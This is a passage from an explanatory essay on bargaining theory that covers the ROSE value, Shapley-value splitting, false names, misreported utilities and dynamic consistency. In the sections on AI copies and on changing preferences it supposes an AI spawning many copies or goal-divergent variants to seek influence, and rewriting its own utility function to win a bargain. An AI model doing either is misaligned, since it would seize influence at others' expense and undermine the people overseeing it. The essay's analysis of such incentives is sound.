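3. Add (0, 41) and (−100, 30). Bob could already produce both by pressing the button and then destroying some utility, so they are duplicates and change nothing.
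4. Take away the button and the power to destroy utility. Bob has lost actions, so he can't get more than 41, but he can still guarantee himself 41. The rest of the 80 goes to Alice.

Like Kalai and Kalai's proof, this one assumes that extra actions can't hurt Bob. Alice's only action here is to pay, so the axiom doesn't cause the problem it did in the game of chicken.

When both parties have actions, the rule considers what would happen if one of them committed to a strategy first. Suppose Alice commits to *s*. If Bob thinks only of himself, he picks the response that is best for him. She offers to pay him just enough to choose the response with the largest total instead, and keeps the rest. If she picks *s* to make her share as large as possible, she gets

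*S*ₐ = maxₛ [ maxₜ (*u*ₐ + *u*ᵦ) − maxₜ *u*ᵦ ],

where *t* is Bob's response. Bob can then propose the actions with the largest total overall, *M*, as long as she still gets *S*ₐ. He keeps *M* − *S*ₐ. If Bob commits first, the roles are reversed and Alice gets *M* − *S*ᵦ. The ROSE value averages the two cases, so Alice gets

½*M* + ½(*S*ₐ − *S*ᵦ)

and Bob gets the remainder. The name stands for random-order surplus extraction.

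For the hot-dog sellers, *M* is 250. If Alice commits first, she chooses the beach. The largest total is then 250, and Bob could get 50 for himself, so she gets 200. If Bob commits to the beach first, the largest total is 200 and Alice could get 100 for herself, so he gets 100. The ROSE value is 125 + 50 = 175 for Alice and 75 for Bob, compared with 150 and 100 under the coco value. Once Alice is at the beach, Bob earns $50 wherever he goes. The coco value includes compensation to Bob for not joining her, on the assumption that he would otherwise do so just to reduce her profits.

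The device that destroys $1,000 of Alice's money doesn't help Bob under this rule. If he commits to using it, Alice gets $1,000 less from her best response, but the largest total also falls by $1,000, so the difference between them, which is what Bob can keep, stays the same.

You can also see the ROSE value as an equal split from a fallback. Alice limits Bob to 50, which is what would be left for him if she had committed first, and Bob limits Alice to 150 for the same reason. These limits waste 50 of the possible 250. Splitting that 50 equally gives Alice 175 and Bob 75 again. Here the fallback comes from parties with different ideas of fairness, each trying to avoid exploitation.

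### More than two parties

The obvious way to extend the rule can give someone less than they could guarantee themselves. It follows the method Diffractor used for the coco value, but uses ROSE to set what each coalition is worth against everyone else.

In a version of Diffractor's example, ten people share a house that will explode unless one of them, Carl, spends $1 on a repair. The house is worth a lot to the others but nothing to Carl. He can guarantee himself $0 by doing nothing, but the rule gives him −$0.80, so he would do better to refuse the deal and let the house explode. In eight of the ten positions in which Carl could join the coalition, all except first and last, some housemates are already in it and others are not. Both groups want the repair, and whichever group includes Carl has to bear the cost, so the coalition loses $1 when he joins.

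Diffractor's final version gives up on coalition values and puts the parties themselves in a random order. Number them from 1 to *n*, and let *V*(*a*, *b*) be what parties *a* to *b* can obtain together after everyone before *b* has chosen a strategy. For the last party, *V*(*a*, *n*) is the largest total utility for parties *a* to *n* that its choice can produce. For any earlier party,

*V*(*a*, *b*) = max [ *V*(*a*, *b* + 1) − *V*(*b* + 1, *b* + 1) ],

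where party *b* chooses its strategy to make this as large as possible. The subtracted term is what the next party could get for itself, and so what it costs to win that party over. Party 1 receives *V*(1, 1). Each later party *b* receives the largest possible *V*(1, *b*) minus the largest possible *V*(1, *b* − 1), which is what it adds to the parties before it. A party's ROSE value is its average over all orders.

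This version gives each party at least its maximin payoff and at most the best payoff it could get without transfers. Both are $0 for Carl, so he gets exactly $0 and the others reimburse him for the repair. The rule also keeps several of the Shapley value's properties, including symmetry and additivity, and still resists threats to destroy utility for free. As with the Shapley value, a random sample of orders would be enough to estimate the payoffs, but Diffractor didn't know an efficient way to compute them for even one order.

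### Bargaining without payments

If the parties can't pay each other, the ROSE value can use the same imaginary currency as Harsanyi's solution. In a simple bargain, where nothing happens unless both agree, Nash's rule gives the parties equal gains over the fallback, measured in this currency, while ROSE gives them equal losses relative to the best result each could get without pushing the other below the fallback.

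In the running example, those best results are 10 for A and 6 for B. At Q, A is 3 short and B is 1 short, and these losses are equal if a unit of B's utility counts three times as much as a unit of A's. This is one of the weightings under which Q maximizes total weighted utility, so Q is a ROSE solution.

The fallback matters much less under the ROSE solution. Suppose the fallback changes to (−100, 0), so A gets −100 if the parties disagree. The Nash rule moves from Q to R, where A gets 0, because disagreement would be so much worse for A. The ROSE solution doesn't change, because the best result each party can hope for is the same. A party's fallback affects this solution only when it limits what the other party can demand. If A can get 6 alone, for instance, B can no longer hope for R.

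Both parties also do at least as well as they would if a coin toss decided who got their favourite outcome and the loser could still walk away. A coin toss between P and R is worth (5, 3), which is much better for A than R, the Nash rule's choice. Comparing a proposed bargain with a coin toss is a useful check, even for someone who rejects the rest of the theory.

Q isn't the only ROSE solution. The points (5, 5.29) and (8.2, 3) also pass the test, so A and B can still disagree about which solution to choose. Diffractor tentatively suggests bargaining again from a new fallback point. A gets at least 5 in every solution and B gets at least 3, so the new fallback is (5, 3). The second round has solutions at (6.6, 5.06), (7, 5) and (7.51, 4.14), which are closer together. The third has only one, at (7.24, 4.6). The method works in this example, but Diffractor hadn't proved that it always does,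 and one reviewer suspected that the same solutions could keep coming back. There is also no proof that every game without payments has a ROSE solution.

### Conditional threats and unpaid bakers

Threat resistance covers only threats that do the same damage however the other party responds. A conditional threat is more effective. In the earlier case, Alice could only pay and Bob chose between (0, 41) and (60, 20). If Alice can also arrange a fine of 21 for taking the first option, and she commits to it, Bob can get at most 20, so she gets 60 instead of 39. If Bob commits first, she still gets 39. The ROSE value moves from (39, 41) to (49.5, 30.5).

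Under ROSE, Alice would gain no more from a $1,000 fine than from a $21 one. The reward for a threat depends on what the person making it wants from the other party, so a harsher threat earns nothing extra. If both parties became expert at conditional threats, whoever committed first could get their favourite outcome, and the average result would be much like a coin toss between the two favourites. ROSE improves on the coco value, but Alice still gains by arranging the fine. Diffractor later reported a different rule that provably avoids this problem, though much of the work on it remained unfinished.

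It isn't clear that a rule should ignore every conditional threat. A commenter gave the example of someone who could break into your house to steal your gold, which you could defend. Your defence makes one of the intruder's options worse, just as Alice's fine worsens one of Bob's. A rule that ignored your defence would treat the gold as the intruder's to take. To tell a threat from a defence, you have to know who was entitled to what, and the utility functions don't contain that information.

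Another commenter described a case where ROSE seems too harsh. Bob has baked a loaf that Alice values at $5 and he has no use for. He can either give it to her or throw it away. Because he gets nothing from either choice, under ROSE she only has to offer him a cent, while the coco value would give them $2.50 each. ROSE protects Alice from someone who threatens to destroy what she values, and in this game a baker withholding his bread is indistinguishable from someone making that threat.

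Bob does slightly better if he phones Alice before baking. If the ingredients cost $1, she has to promise him $1.01 to make the loaf worth baking. If there is only a 50% chance that she will want bread, she can promise $1.01 whether or not she wants it, or $2.02 only if she does. Bob now covers his costs on average, but still earns only a cent.

Bob, the baker, needs to be able to commit to a minimum price to earn a normal profit. If Alice can also commit to a maximum price, whoever commits first claims the whole $5, and ROSE gives them $2.50 each. But "no bread unless you pay" has the same form as a conditional threat, so a rule that ignored all such threats would also take away Bob's profit.

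## Who counts as a party, and whether parties tell the truth

Every rule discussed so far starts with a list of parties and a utility function for each. Someone has to write the list and find out the utility functions, usually by asking the parties. A party may gain by appearing on the list more than once or by reporting a false utility function.

### Counting one side twice

Suppose there are only two options, A's favourite and B's favourite. Each party values its favourite at 1 and the other option at 0, and the fallback is worth 0 to both. If *p* is the chance of A's favourite, the Nash product is *p* × (1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* is one half. Now suppose A is listed twice, under two names. The product becomes *p* × *p* × (1 − *p*), and A's favourite gets a two-thirds chance. With nine names, that chance would be 90%.

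The Nash rule is less sensitive to duplicate parties when a good compromise is available. In the running example, policies P, Q and R are worth (10, 0), (7, 5) and (0, 6) to A and B, and the solution stays at Q when A is counted twice. Counting A three times moves it to a lottery between P and Q worth (7.5, 4.17). Adding up utilities can be far more sensitive. If P and R are the only options and each party's utilities are scaled to a maximum of 1, the totals are tied, and counting A twice selects P, which leaves B with nothing.

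Adding a duplicate of A does not change the Kalai–Smorodinsky or egalitarian solution here, because both equalize gains and the duplicate always gains exactly what A does. But both solutions also treat people who happen to agree as one party. If 999 people want one option and one person wants the other, each option gets a 50% chance. A rule that favours larger groups will also favour a single party pretending to be a group, unless someone checks who the parties are.

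The Nash rule also penalizes parties for merging. If two parties with the same favourite merge, their chance of getting it falls from two thirds to one half. Chae and Heidhues, in *Nash Bargaining Solution with Coalitions and The Joint Bargaining Paradox*, find the same effect in their extension of Nash's solution. Forming a coalition doesn't benefit its members when any agreement must be unanimous, because each member already has a veto, but it can benefit them in other situations.

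### Splitting under the Shapley value

Under the Shapley value, a party that splits in two can raise or lower its total share. Suppose A and B earn 1 together and nothing apart, so each gets 1/2. If B splits into two parts and the work requires both, all three parties are equally essential and B's side gets 2/3. If either part can do B's whole job, A adds 1 unless it joins first, which happens in a third of the possible orders, so A gets 2/3 and B's side gets 1/3.

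Copying helps B again if A and B are substitutes, so that either could earn the 1 alone. Each gets 1/2 at first, and B gets 2/3 after making a copy. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) proves that a party never loses by copying itself if each party adds less to a larger coalition than to a smaller one.

| Who can earn the 1 | B's share as one party | B's share as two |
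|---|---|---|
| A with both parts of B | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| A with either part of B | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Anyone alone | 1/2 | 2/3 |

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, study payments to people who supply training data. Using the example in which every part is essential, they prove that no scheme can both pay each name its exact Shapley value and remove the incentive to invent names. If ten parties are all essential, each gets 10%, but one that splits into ten names gets 10 of 19 equal shares, or 53%. A fee for each extra name would limit this. With two original parties, a second name raises B's share by 1/6 and a third raises it by another 1/12, so a fee of 0.1 would stop B at two names.

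Commenters on LessWrong discussed a similar case, a factory with ten workers. Each worker produces 1 unit, but only if the owner takes part, so the owner's Shapley value is 5 and each worker's is 0.5. If the factory has two owners and can't run without both, the owners get 6.67 between them and each worker gets 0.33. One commenter imagined the workers replying that the list of parties should also include the people who built the factory, the scientists behind its machines and the parents whose wealth the owner inherited. Adding them would shrink the owner's share, and the factory's output doesn't determine who belongs on the list.

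### Weighted parties

The obvious remedy is to give each of A's two names half a vote. In the Nash rule a weight is an exponent, so the product becomes √*p* × √*p* × (1 − *p*), which equals the original *p* × (1 − *p*). Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, derived weighted Nash solutions by replicating the parties, so giving a party a weight of 2 is the same as counting it twice. For moral theories, the rule that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use already takes credences as weights. If someone with 50% credence in a theory divides it into two versions that agree about the case at hand, with 25% credence in each, the solution doesn't change.

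Weights don't fully solve the problem for the Shapley value. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2014) considers three voters with two votes each. One voter splits into two with one vote each, so the total weight stays the same. The Shapley value measures each voter's power by how often their votes turn a losing coalition into a winning one.

| Votes needed to win | Power before the split | Combined power after it |
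|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33% | 33% |
| 5 | 33% | 17% |
| 6 | 33% | 50% |

Aziz and colleagues prove that splitting in two can at most double a voter's power, and that telling whether any split would help is computationally hard in general. *Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games* (2021) shows that when several large voters split at once, their total power can't exceed twice their share of the votes. Weights therefore limit the damage from splitting in voting, but doubling one's power is still a large gain.

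Burnat and Davidson instead group names that seem to belong together, then calculate Shapley values for the groups. They tested this on simulated data suppliers who submitted copies or near-copies of their data under false names. Cheating multiplied the suppliers' payments by 1.74 under the ordinary Shapley value and by 0.96 after grouping, so they no longer gained from it. But the method detected cheats by the similarity of their data, so it can't link two names that hold separate halves of a dataset without other evidence, such as account records or identity checks. It can also merge honest suppliers whose data are similar. If the parties were people, the same mistake would take away someone's vote because she agreed with someone else.

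### Sub-agents and copies of AI systems

Nobody can check the identity of a sub-agent. In a 2025 account of agents as coalitions, the AI researcher Richard Ngo defines a sub-agent as a roughly consistent cluster of beliefs and goals within a larger agent. The number of sub-agents depends on how much consistency you require. Under a strict standard, a person's desires about a single object form a sub-agent, while under a loose one a whole ideology does. If every sub-agent had equal weight, the choice of standard could decide what the agent does. Weighting sub-agents by their actual influence on behaviour would avoid this, but it would only describe how the agent already works, without making the result fair.

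AI systems have clearer boundaries, but they are easy to copy. An AI that expected to bargain with a rival under an equally weighted Nash rule could start 999 copies of itself and, if the rival didn't do the same, get its way 99.9% of the time. Giving one weight to each original system would prevent this as long as everyone could trace the copies. This rule becomes harder to apply if developers train the copies further, because their goals may diverge. A copy with slightly different goals has some claim to be a separate party, and an AI seeking influence could create such variants deliberately.

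Another option is to base weights on resources such as computing power. A thousand copies sharing the same hardware would then together count for no more than one copy using all of it. This works well for AI systems deciding whether to merge, since resources largely determine what each could do without a deal. It would work poorly for weighing people's interests, since most people own very little computing power.

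### Parties that contribute nothing

The null-player axiom gives nothing to a party that adds nothing to any coalition. Future people can't do anything for those alive today, and most wild animals can neither join an agreement nor increase its members' gains. An AI system that divided resources by Shapley value would give nothing to either group.

In a LessWrong discussion, one commenter gave a practical defense of the axiom that parties who contribute nothing receive nothing. The commenter argued that such parties have nothing to bargain with, and that if they received shares anyway, anyone could demand more for a pet rock, dead grandparents or imaginary friends. Another commenter objected that the axiom builds a disputed value into a supposedly neutral rule. The pet rock example is a good reason to have some test of who counts, but contribution is only one possible test. A test based on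 the ability to suffer would also exclude the rock, and it would include many animals.

Other rules can give more to parties that contribute little or nothing. If three parties with linear utility divide a sum of money by the Nash rule, each gets a third even if one of them did nothing to earn it, because under this rule nothing happens without everyone's consent. A weighted sum also ignores contributions, which is why utilitarians have little trouble including animals.

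A defender of the null-player axiom can reply that the other parties may care about those who contribute nothing. Parents care about their children, and many people care about wildlife, so their utility functions already include these interests. This is a good answer for a loved child, but it gives nothing to animals that nobody cares about. It also makes the child's share depend on the parent's bargaining position, and the same problem arises for animals that people do care about. Suppose A gets $50 from a deal and gives a fifth of it, $10, to protect animals. If A were less useful to the others and got only $20, the animals would get $4, although their needs would be the same.

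Caring about the animals also exposes A to threats, because it gives B a reason to threaten animals that were safe when nobody cared about them. Suppose B could harm the animals at no cost, and A would pay up to $1,000 to prevent it. Under the coco value, A would have to pay B $500, just as Alice had to pay for Bob's device.

A designer could instead include animals and future people as parties and appoint someone to speak for them. But if each future person has the same weight as a living person, and there are nine future people for every living one, future people would get 90% of the influence in the two-option case. The number of future people also depends on which policy the system chooses, so the list of parties would depend on the outcome of the bargain. Giving future people a fixed total weight avoids both problems, but bargaining theory doesn't determine what that weight should be.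 If people who care about animals or future generations also keep those concerns in their own utility functions, the same interests are counted twice.

### Risk aversion and lying

Once the list is settled, the parties still have to report their utilities honestly. Suppose two parties split $1 under the Nash rule, and get nothing if they disagree. One has linear utility, and the other's utility is the square root of the amount it receives. If *x* is the second party's share, the rule maximizes √*x* × (1 − *x*), which gives *x* = 1/3.

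At an equal split, an extra cent would increase either party's money by 2%. That would raise the linear party's utility by 2% but the square-root party's by only about 1%, so moving a cent to the linear party increases the product of their utilities. Moving more money keeps increasing the product until the linear party has twice as much as the other. The square-root party could claim to have linear utility and get 50 cents instead of 33. It would also gain by lying under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which would give it 38 cents if it were honest.

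A party with square-root utility is risk averse, so it would accept a certain 25 cents in place of a coin toss for the whole dollar. Richard Kihlstrom, Alvin Roth and David Schmeidler proved in 1981 that, under both rules, a party does better against a more risk-averse opponent. In *Nash bargaining and risk aversion* (2016), Rausser and Simon accept the theorem but argue that the link is fragile, because under the Nash rule it depends on how the parties feel about gambles with bad outcomes, including a breakdown in talks. For example, a party whose utility is linear up to 20 cents and then rises smoothly with the logarithm of the amount is more cautious than the square-root party about every gamble between amounts above 20 cents. But against an opponent with linear utility it gets 38 cents, while the square-root party gets 33, because it is less afraid of ending up with very little.

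Risk aversion can even help a party in bargaining. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, considered agreements that might leave a party worse off than no agreement. A more risk-averse party then gets better terms to compensate for the risk. In a model by the economist Martin Osborne, where parties are unsure about each other's attitudes to risk, a party may want to seem more risk-averse than it is. A designer therefore can't correct for lies by assuming they all go in the same direction.

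When the parties are dividing a single good, lying may do little harm. *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002) summarizes earlier work on cases where everyone knows how the parties rank outcomes but not their attitudes to risk. If nobody can claim to enjoy risk, each party's best strategy under the Nash rule is to report the least risk-averse utility function that fits its ranking. With a single good, both parties then report linear utility and get half each, so asking about their utilities achieves nothing.

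Lying does more damage when there is a compromise to lose. In the running example, B could say that Q is worth only 2 instead of 5, and A could say that it is worth 4 instead of 7. The table gives the parties' true utilities under the Nash rule:

| Who lies | Policy selected | Utility of A | Utility of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Q | 7 | 5 |
| Only B | 75% Q, 25% R | 5.25 | 5.25 |
| Only A | 83% Q, 17% P | 7.5 | 4.17 |
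| Both | 50% P, 50% R | 5 | 3 |

Each party gains if it is the only one to lie. If both lie, Q looks worse than a coin toss between P and R, so they get the coin toss, even though neither prefers it to Q.

Some results are more encouraging. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, studied two parties who divide several goods and may report any utility functions that don't imply a taste for risk. For a class of rules that includes the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, one possible equilibrium is the division that a competitive market would produce if both parties started with equal incomes. Kıbrıs found similar equilibria for public goods, which everyone shares, but also constructed examples in which the parties' lies lead to an inefficient result. A chatbot's policy is more like a public good than a set of goods to divide, so its developers can draw only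 limited reassurance from Sobel's result.

### Making honesty pay

Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, shows what can be lost by removing the incentive to lie. A mediator helps a seller and a buyer agree on a price. The object is worth either $0 or $80 to the seller and either $20 or $100 to the buyer. Each knows only their own value and thinks the other's two possible values are equally likely. The mediator's first plan is to recommend a trade whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does, at a price halfway between their values.

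If the object is worth $0 to the seller and he says so, the price will be $10 or $50, and he expects $30 on average. If he claims it is worth $80 to him, he loses the sale when the buyer values it at only $20 but gets $90 when the buyer values it at $100, so he expects $45 on average. A buyer who values the object at $100 has the same incentive to understate its value.

The mediator has to let some good trades fail to make honesty worthwhile. An eager trader is a seller who values the object at $0 or a buyer who values it at $100, and the others are reluctant. In Myerson's improved plan, two eager traders always trade at $50. An eager trader and a reluctant one trade with probability 5/6, at a price equal to the reluctant trader's value. An eager trader expects $33.33 whether they lie or tell the truth, so they gain nothing by lying. However, a good trade falls through in one case out of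 twelve.

A cleverer procedure wouldn't help. By the revelation principle, a mediator can reproduce the equilibrium of any procedure with a plan under which each party does best by telling the truth. The mediator asks for the truth, works out how each party would have lied under the original procedure, and carries out the outcome those lies would have produced. It is therefore enough to compare honest plans, and among those that treat the seller and buyer alike and never make anyone trade at a loss, none produces more trade than this one.

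An AI mediator would also need to keep what each party tells it secret from the other, because Myerson's plan works only if the parties report separately. If an eager seller learned that the buyer was eager too, he would expect $66.67 from lying and only $50 from telling the truth.

The Nash rule needs changing to handle private information. Myerson (1984), in *Two-Person Bargaining Problems with Incomplete Information*, generalizes it by choosing among honest plans. Zeng, Ohnishi and colleagues (1995), in *On Arbitration for the Bayesian Collective Choice Problem*, discuss an earlier version that uses Harsanyi and Selten's product, which multiplies the expected gains of every possible kind of trader, each raised to the power of that kind's probability. In Myerson's example, the plan that maximizes this product while treating the seller and buyer alike has an eager and a reluctant trader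 do business only half the time, with the reluctant one getting all the gain. Reluctant traders expect $5 instead of nothing, but worthwhile trades now fail in a quarter of all cases. Zeng and colleagues argue that an arbitrator should instead maximize their own measure of fairness, because arbitration differs from bargaining.

### Changing one's own preferences

If a system could observe utilities directly, for example by inspecting an AI's code, lying about them would no longer work. But a party could still gain by actually changing its preferences. An AI with square-root utility could rewrite itself to have linear utility before splitting the dollar, and get 50 cents instead of 33. Measured by its original utility function, its utility would rise from 0.58 to 0.71. A person could do much the same by sending a negotiator who cares less about risk, or by learning to resent compromise.

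This can be worse than lying, because the changes may last. The rewritten AI might later accept gambles that its former self would have rejected, and people who have taught themselves to hate Q will get less out of it if they end up with it. A designer could use the preferences that parties had before they knew which rule would apply. That would remove the incentive to change them, but it would ignore people who had changed their minds for good reasons, and it would require a reliable record of the earlier preferences.

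### Sub-agents, contracts and honesty

The alignment researcher John Wentworth has argued both for and against modelling agents as groups of sub-agents. In 2019 he pointed out that a common argument for expected utility rules out only agents that others can exploit through a series of bad trades. A committee whose members each have a veto can avoid such trades without having a single utility function. Suppose A and B are sub-agents that can each veto a change of policy. An agent that follows R won't switch to Q, because B would lose one unit, and an agent that follows Q won't switch to R, because A would lose seven. The policy the agent ends up with therefore depends on the one it started with. Wentworth thought that a committee of this kind described financial markets, and perhaps people, better than a single utility function does.

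In 2023 Wentworth and David Lorell argued that such a committee would tend not to last, because its members could gain by giving up their vetoes in advance. Suppose the agent is equally likely to start with P or R, and can then switch to Q. A would veto the move from P and B would veto the move from R, so with vetoes they expect (5, 3). If they agree beforehand to always switch, they expect (7, 5). After enough deals like this, the agent acts as if it had one utility function.

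That argument is persuasive if the sub-agents know each other's utilities and can enforce their deals. Ngo doubts that these conditions usually hold. A sub-agent may only be able to learn another's utilities by asking, and the other may lie. Ngo therefore expects sub-agents to prefer procedures that are incentive compatible, meaning that each does best by following them honestly. They could divide responsibility for different kinds of decision, vote between pairs of options, or choose one member at random to decide. They would bargain over procedures rather than outcomes, so they wouldn't need to foresee every choice they might face.

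His best-known example is cutting a cake, where one party cuts and the other chooses. This guarantees each party what they consider at least half, but it doesn't always reward honesty. Suppose half the cake is chocolate and half is vanilla. Alice likes both equally, and Bob cares only about chocolate. If Alice knows Bob's tastes, she can put 51% of the chocolate in one piece and everything else in the other. Bob takes the first piece and Alice gets almost three quarters of the cake, so Bob would have done better to hide his tastes.

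One commenter replied to Ngo that two merging AIs would want an outcome on the Pareto frontier, and could reach it by becoming a single expected-utility maximizer, after a coin toss if necessary. But Myerson's example shows that when the parties have private information, a plan that always reaches the frontier may give them a reason to lie, and a plan that removes this reason may have to give up some good deals. The commenter's reply is therefore much stronger for AIs that can read each other's goals than for sub-agents that have to rely on what the others report.

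Ngo describes his theory as vague and tentative, and accepts that incentive-compatible procedures are hard to design. For conflicts over values, he favours letting one member's vote, drawn at random, decide the outcome, which gives nobody a reason to misstate their favourite option. But if members can make deals before the draw, each can gain by adopting an extreme position and demanding concessions in return for dropping it.

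## Consistency over time and between beliefs

A random draw can settle a conflict when no compromise is available, but only if the system that makes the draw accepts the result. A bargaining rule can give the system a reason to reject it. The rule can also lead the system to abandon a plan that every party wanted, so a system that bargains may not behave like one rational agent.

### Diamond's coin

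Suppose a system has one dose of a medicine that A and B need equally. Each values getting it at 1 and missing out at 0. Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, used a choice like this to argue against Harsanyi's weighted sum. Many people think tossing a fair coin is better than giving the dose to A or to B outright, because it gives both a chance. But a weighted sum can never rank the toss above both alternatives, as the earlier example of paperclips and staples showed.

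The product of expected utilities favours tossing a fair coin for the dose, since the product is 0.25 for the toss and 0 if either party is certain to get the dose. But if A wins, giving A the dose now has a product of 0, while tossing again has a product of 0.25. A system that reapplies the rule after each toss will therefore never stop tossing, even if each toss spoils 1% of the dose. After 100 such tosses, only 37% of the medicine would be left and neither party would have received any.

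In *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, Bradley and Stefánsson describe three ways to handle a conflict between a plan and later preferences. A myopic agent does whatever looks best at each moment, so it keeps tossing. A sophisticated agent predicts its own later choices and plans around them. If it can't bind itself, it will see that tossing is pointless because no toss would be final. A resolute agent sticks to its original plan, so it tosses once and gives the dose to the winner.

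According to Bradley and Stefánsson, most decision theorists think that rationality requires sophistication. But the case against the coin also assumes that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. Bradley and Stefánsson argue that someone who cares about how chances are distributed may reasonably reject this assumption. B has already had a fair chance, so giving A the dose after a toss is different from giving it to A without one. This convincingly describes how people treat coin tosses. A system could follow the same reasoning if it kept a record of past draws or treated the result of each draw as the new fallback point. In the second case, once A had won, another toss would leave A worse off than the fallback, so the Nash rule would exclude it.

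### Bargaining once over whole policies

Refusing to toss again is not enough to keep the system consistent if it learns something new before it acts. Suppose a test will show whether the medicine suits A or B, and everyone agrees that the two results are equally likely. The party it suits would gain 10 from it, and the other would gain 2. The system could apply the Nash rule after the test, or the parties could agree on a policy before it.

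| Plan | Expected utilities if it suits A | Expected utilities if it suits B | Expected utilities before the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargain after the test | (5, 1) | (1, 5) | (3, 3) |
| Agree beforehand to give it to the party it suits | (10, 0) | (0, 10) | (5, 5) |

Before the test, the Nash rule selects the second plan, which both parties prefer. After the test, it selects a coin toss whatever the result, because with one indivisible good its choice doesn't depend on who would benefit more. A system that bargains at each step therefore ends up with a plan that is worse for both parties. The test is also useless to such a system, since a coin toss without it is worth the same 3 to each party.

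Gustafsson (2021), in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*, makes a similar argument against ex-ante prioritarianism, the view that we should adjust each person's expected wellbeing to give priority to the worse off, then choose the option with the largest total. Gustafsson argues that this view recommends series of choices that lower everyone's expected wellbeing. The Nash rule has a similar structure, because maximizing a product of expected gains is the same as maximizing the sum of their logarithms. The medicine example shows that it can fail in the same way. This is a serious problem for a system that bargains again whenever it learns something.

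The obvious remedy is to bargain once, over complete policies, and keep the resulting weights, which is also what brought the Nash rule closer to Harsanyi's fixed weights. In the medicine example, both parties gain 5, so their weights are equal. If the test favours A, giving A the dose has a weighted total of 10 and giving it to B has a total of 2, so the system has no reason to depart from the plan. Equal weights also solve the problem of repeated tosses. The system is then indifferent between handing over the dose and tossing again, so it only has to follow the rule that the winner gets the dose. If another toss would lower the weighted total at all, the system will strictly prefer to stop. It still has to keep the agreed weights when the party that loses the test wants to bargain again.

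### Giving up the independence axiom

Garrabrant, who defends the Nash rule as part of a wider theory of geometric averages, accepts that it conflicts with expected utility theory and rejects the independence axiom. His example is a married couple choosing where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, but there is an 80% chance that Bob will be offered a job in California that he would love. Garrabrant gives no utilities, but the following numbers fit his story, with a fallback of zero for both:

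| Plan | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Atlanta | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| California (2, 10) if offered, otherwise Boston | 2 | 8.8 | 17.6 |
| California (2, 10) if offered, otherwise Atlanta | 2.2 | 8.2 | 18.04 |

If California were not a possibility, they would choose Boston. Once they include it, they choose Atlanta as the backup, because Bob already does so well if he gets the job. Adding the same 80% chance of California to both options reverses their preference, which violates the independence axiom.

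The standard objection is that anyone who violates the axiom can be exploited, an argument that the forum post *On The Independence Axiom* describes and questions. Here, someone could wait until the job falls through and then offer to let the couple switch to Boston for a penny. Garrabrant replies that the couple would refuse because they are "updateless", meaning they follow the policy that looked best before they learned about the job, even though they now know that California is impossible. He thinks they could reason this way even if they had never discussed a backup, by working out what they would have agreed to. He also thinks one person could sensibly treat her own conflicting preferences this way.

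One reader objected that Bob would still be happier in Boston, and that both might do better if Alice agreed to Boston in return for compensation. Garrabrant agreed that payments would change the answer, but had deliberately chosen a decision so large that compensation might be impossible. Another objection was that the couple's choice is a decision procedure, and that calling it a preference makes a compromise look like a new kind of rationality.

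This disagreement matters less once the couple have committed to a plan. The weights from their bargain are 1/2.2 for Alice and 1/8.2 for Bob. With these weights, Atlanta scores about 1.49 and Boston about 1.40, so a couple who maximized this weighted sum would also move to Atlanta. Someone who saw only what each couple did after the job fell through couldn't tell them apart. The bargaining couple violate independence in how they set the weights.

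Two philosophical papers disagree about whether violating the axiom is irrational. *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory* defends the axiom by considering series of choices. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) claims that such arguments fail if people's attitudes to uncertain prospects help define what they want. A preference for fair chances seems to be such an attitude, so the second paper offers some support for Garrabrant.

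Reconstructing an agreement that nobody made raises a practical problem. If the couple had given the job only a 10% chance, the same rule would have chosen Boston as the backup. So where they live now depends on how likely they once thought the job was, even though it didn't happen, and Alice has a reason to remember it as likely. An AI system could avoid this by recording its probabilities and the agreed policy in advance, but not for possibilities that nobody has thought of.

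### One bargain or many

The parties also have to decide how much to include in one bargain. As Jenny's two moral choices showed, the Nash rule can miss good trades when it is applied to one issue at a time. Suppose there are two issues, and on each, one party gets its way and the other gets nothing. A values winning the first at 10 and the second at 1, while B values the first at 1 and the second at 10. If they bargain over each issue separately, the Nash rule gives each party an even chance of winning each one, so each expects 5 + 0.5 = 5.5. If they bargain over both together, A wins the first, B wins the second, and each gets 10.

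If the second issue comes up a year later, the parties also need a commitment. Suppose B gives way on the first issue and the system then bargains afresh over the second. The system will toss a coin, so A can expect 10.5 in total and B only 5. If B foresees this, B won't give way on the first issue.

Counting past gains helps only partly. Suppose the system doesn't foresee the second issue and decides the first by a coin toss. If A wins, the system gives B the second issue and both finish with 10. If B wins, B has gained only 1, and the product of total utilities is highest when B has a 45% chance of winning the second issue. A then expects 0.55 and B expects 5.5. Later bargaining can't change the fact that the first issue went to the party that cared less about it.

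Fixing the weights in advance avoids this mistake but can be unfair if the future differs from what the parties expected. Suppose A and B agree on equal weights because of the two issues above, and ten more disputes arise, each worth 10 to A and 9 to B. With equal weights, A wins all ten and gains 100, while B gains nothing. A new bargain over the ten disputes would give A 50 and B 45. The parties could agree in advance to renegotiate after a surprise this large, but whoever was losing would have a reason to claim that ordinary bad luck was such a surprise.

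Consistency therefore conflicts with fairness. Long-lasting weights suit partners who can foresee most of their disputes, such as two firms with a fixed contract. They are harder to defend for a system that will serve a whole population for decades, because nobody can foresee what it will have to decide.

### When the parties disagree about facts

So far A and B have agreed on the probabilities. Harsanyi's theorem requires this, because its unanimity premise concerns lotteries whose odds everyone accepts. People who disagree about facts can want the same policy because they expect different results from it.

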